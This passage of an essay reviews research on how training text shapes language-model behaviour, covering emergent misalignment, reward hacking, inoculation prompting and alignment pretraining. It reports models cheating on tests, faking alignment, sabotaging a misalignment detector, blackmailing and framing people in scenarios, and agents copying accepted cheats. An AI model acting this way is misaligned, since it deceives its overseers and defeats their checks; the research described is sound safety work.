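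The experiment was also small. Its models had 1 billion weights and were trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, and the best share of abuse in the training data could be very different for a model trained on trillions. Other methods of correction gained less consistently. Training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced toxicity to 27.45 in the 10% model and 38.86 in the clean one, but training on sample answers alone left the two almost equal, at 37.62 and 39.27. Toxicity in these tests mostly means abusive language, which the older boy didn't use.

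Still, training on abusive text made the uncorrected models behave worse, even though the text wasn't about AI. One would expect this of a base model, because it produces more abusive text when more of the writers it learns from are abusive.

### Reading about AI

A fact learned in training can change what a model does later, even if the prompt doesn't mention it. This is called out-of-context learning. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary report from January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether out-of-context learning could make a model cheat. They used synthetic document training, which is further training on machine-written articles or stories.

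One set of documents described a Claude that often reward hacks, which means getting a high score while defeating the purpose of the task, and the other described a Claude that never does. Both sets used similar vocabulary to discuss cheating, and neither contained examples of it. The researchers then gave the models tempting tasks, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone with known faults.

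The largest model cheated 4.7% of the time before this training, 9.1% after reading about the cheating Claude and 3.5% after reading about the honest one. For a Haiku model, the rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. Two other models responded to only one of the sets. Since the sets shared a topic and much of their wording, the difference probably came from their different claims about Claude.

In the largest model, even the documents about the honest Claude raised the share of responses that reasoned about how to earn reward from 0.5% to 2.2%, but they reduced cheating. So a model can cheat less after reading about cheating even if it thinks about it more. The effects were modest, though, and realistic post-training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, including deception. Some of the criteria for cheating were also vague, such as whether the model had used "overly complex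 or pretentious language".

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a much larger effect by changing the training text from the start. They compared four models of 6.9 billion weights that differed only in their training text about AI. For two of them, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two options, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers intend. In one scenario, an AI could secretly make its successor loyal to itself.

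| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices in scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good documents worked just as well in scenarios they didn't cover, so the model hadn't merely memorised answers. The effect also lasted through post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents then made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. But the models only had to choose between two written options, which is easier than behaving well, and they were too weak for realistic tests.

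The model with the best conduct was trained on far more text about misconduct than the model whose training data had most mentions of AI removed. In many of the good documents, an AI considers the wrong action and explains why it won't take it. The bad documents had much less effect, perhaps because the web already contains many stories about sinister computers. After post-training, the model that had been given bad documents throughout training made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. This resembles the 4chan result. Bad documents added only late in training could cause a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

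### Practice in doing wrong

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents explaining how to cheat on programming tasks. These documents did not by themselves make it more misaligned. It became more misaligned when the researchers trained it on real programming tasks and it learned to earn rewards by cheating. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model then considered harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the study, it wrote a weaker tool for detecting misalignment.

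Their documents explained how cheating works, while those of Hu and colleagues described Claude as a cheat. The hypothesis predicts this contrast, but the two studies also measured different behaviour, so they aren't directly comparable.

Betley and colleagues had already shown that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in other ways. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small set of examples) to write code with security flaws. It then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued for enslaving humans. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

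Fine-tuning on text other than code can also make a model misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of the researchers' open-ended questions. After similar training on good advice, the rate was never above 0.42%.

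*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises a common explanation, which is that bad code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant. To predict the code, the model shifts toward that character, whose views extend to subjects other than code. Although the training examples don't describe anyone, they are evidence of what sort of person would write them.

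The training data that produces emergent misalignment can be surprisingly mild. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced some by training a model to express unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model nonetheless "perceives" malice in these answers. It may instead have inferred only that the Assistant is perverse.

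### Villains on the web

Vetter and colleagues also came closest to testing descriptions of other people's wrongdoing. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that caused emergent misalignment when amplified, then searched a million web pages for text that activated those features. They found fan pages about fictional villains, accounts of abuse and domination, and many sarcastic political blog posts. As with the "evil" persona vector, the model seems to use the same concepts for reading and for acting.

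Next, they made up a user request for each page and trained models to give the page, with web clutter removed, as the Assistant's reply. At most 4.6% of the models' answers were misaligned, and in the run with that rate about a third of the answers were incoherent. Another model then used the pages as inspiration to write new conversations between a user and an assistant. But training on those conversations raised the rate of misaligned answers to about 10%, with few incoherent answers.

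The content also mattered. In one comparison on Gemma 3, 10.4% of answers were misaligned after training on conversations inspired by the selected pages, compared with 4.0% for random pages. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the training linked the Assistant to a villain already represented in the model, rather than creating a new one.

This fits the hypothesis well, because an answer in which the Assistant gives a user cruel advice implies a lot about the Assistant, unlike a page about a supervillain. But the experiment has two weaknesses. Incoherent answers couldn't count as misaligned, so if training damaged a model, the results may understate how misaligned it became. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the conversations had their effect because of their format or because a model had written them.

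### Why permission helps

If emergent misalignment comes from what bad behaviour implies about the Assistant, an innocent explanation for the behaviour should reduce the misalignment. Betley and colleagues found much less misalignment when the insecure code in their training data had an educational purpose.

Tan and colleagues turned this into a method called inoculation prompting. During training, they put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example, then removed it for testing. Models trained this way gave far fewer misaligned answers than models trained on the same examples without the instruction. The method worked for insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes.

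Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the flawed code less surprising, so there is less error to correct, and training puts less pressure on the model to change how the Assistant behaves in general. Similarly, a reader who knows that a publisher asked for a villain won't conclude from the villain's lines that the novelist is cruel.

The meaning of the instruction matters. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention them failed. In another experiment, the researchers taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers in capital letters with the instruction "You are Bob." Afterwards, the model tended to answer in capitals but not in Spanish. A corresponding test with Alice, a character who writes in capitals, worked less well.

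The Decoder reports that inoculation also worked in experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Models allowed to cheat during training became less misaligned, while models strictly warned not to became more misaligned. A model that cheats despite a warning has to be playing a character who ignores warnings. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that instructions which bring out more bad behaviour before training tend to prevent more of it afterwards.

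Giving a model permission to do something doesn't stop it from learning to do it. The models that Tan and colleagues inoculated still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed. They also occasionally gave misaligned answers, and did so more often in response to some prompts about writing code.

### Whether the character really changes

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data rather than a change of character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test question was from the training examples in the model's activations. Questions that were further away tended to draw less evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content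 reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

This is good evidence against a complete change of character, because a model that had simply become evil should be evil in every situation. Li and colleagues also found no such pattern when they only instructed a model to be evil. But a partial change of character could still depend on the situation. For example, a person in the habit of giving spiteful advice may be pleasant in other conversations.

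In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that after harmful fine-tuning, some models that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, while others described themselves as aligned. The models that described themselves as aligned may have an inconsistent character, or a character that lies about itself. The misalignment can be easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), further training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused.

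### Copying an accepted cheat

A model can also pick up bad conduct from a conversation, without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, so that no correct program could pass every test. Vaid forbade them to write code just to satisfy the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

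In teams, the agents could read a record of each other's work. When the record included a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The agents apparently took acceptance as permission. One sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 agents cheat, even with no cheat to copy. But they could also learn how to cheat from the record. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw.

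Permission had the opposite effect in inoculation because the researchers withdrew it before testing, whereas Vaid's agents still had it when they decided what to do. Their behaviour also depended on what was in their context. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

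These results count against a simple version of the hypothesis, because the record was about other agents. In one experiment, an agent cheated in 12 of 60 cases when it was shown working code for the cheat, up from 4 of 60 without the code. Attributing the code to a teammate made no further difference. But a model that sees a cheat doesn't necessarily copy it. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

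### Advice and admirable stories

If bad examples can make an assistant worse in general, good ones might make it better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Claude Sonnet 4, which, in tests using fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table shows how often it did these things after different kinds of further training.

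| Further training | Amount of text | Misaligned conduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI not giving in to similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of those examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

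Giving reasons helped far more than showing the right action alone. The result for the advice is the most surprising, because in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it. Talking about dilemmas wasn't enough by itself. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of the values it wants Claude to have, and without that step the rate was 19%.

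The researchers also tried synthetic document training, with articles about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Together, these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one test. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. They described the AI's thinking as well as its actions, so they also gave its reasons.

In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that identity matters. The model seems to have learned in training how Claude behaves more than how it should behave under any name. Kutasov and colleagues think that without enough safety training for a situation, a model falls back on what it learned about AI characters in pretraining, including from science fiction.

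*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes starting earlier, by pretraining the model on ordinary documents alongside short first-person reflections in the voice of the character that later becomes the assistant. A chapter about the older boy's lie could stay in the training text, followed by a few sentences in which the future assistant says what was wrong with the lie.

### Whom the text is about

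Brazilek and Tidmarsh made the most direct comparison in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,400 documents each. One set presented concern for animals' welfare as good practice, without mentioning AI, while the other presented it as something that AI assistants naturally have. The model trained on the documents about AI assistants gave noticeably more compassionate answers to questions about animals.

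This is what the hypothesis predicts, but the documents differed in more than whom they were about. The template for the AI documents referred to "empathy for non-human entities", while the other referred more vaguely to "welfare considerations". The effect of such documents can also fade with further training. In a related experiment, a model trained on documents about compassion scored 77% on the same questions, against 40% for a model trained on compassionate answers. After training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the two models scored nearly the same.

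*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a more troubling example. A GPT-4.1 model had become misaligned through training on unpopular tastes. When the original model was trained on the misaligned model's descriptions of itself, it became misaligned too, mostly in tasks where it could act. Training on the original model's own self-descriptions had no similar effect. The content of the misaligned model's descriptions may be responsible, but models can also pass on traits through text that doesn't mention those traits, which is called subliminal learning.

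A better, broader version of the hypothesis is that text changes a model's conduct when the text is evidence about the character the model will play. This would explain why flawed code and wise advice about a user's dilemma can both change how the Assistant behaves. The code isn't about AI and the advice isn't about the adviser, but each is evidence about the character of whoever wrote it. A base model has no fixed character, so it becomes more abusive when more of the writers it has read are abusive.

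The broader version explains more but is harder to refute, because almost any result can be read afterwards as evidence about a character. Nobody would have guessed in advance, for example, that recorder solos were a warning sign. The distance measure in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* at least predicts, before training, which questions will get the worst answers. A sharper test of the hypothesis would use two sets of stories that are identical except that a boy tells the lie in one and the family's AI tells it in the other. If the hypothesis is right, both sets should improve a model's understanding of why the lie was cruel, but only the stories about the AI should make the model more likely to tell such lies.

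Text about other people can also affect a model's conduct by changing what it expects of them. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that training on descriptions of AI users changed how much models trusted and cooperated with others, and that documents about misaligned AI produced a different pattern. After reading a lot about users who lie, an assistant might doubt the younger boy when he says his dog is missing, without becoming less honest itself.
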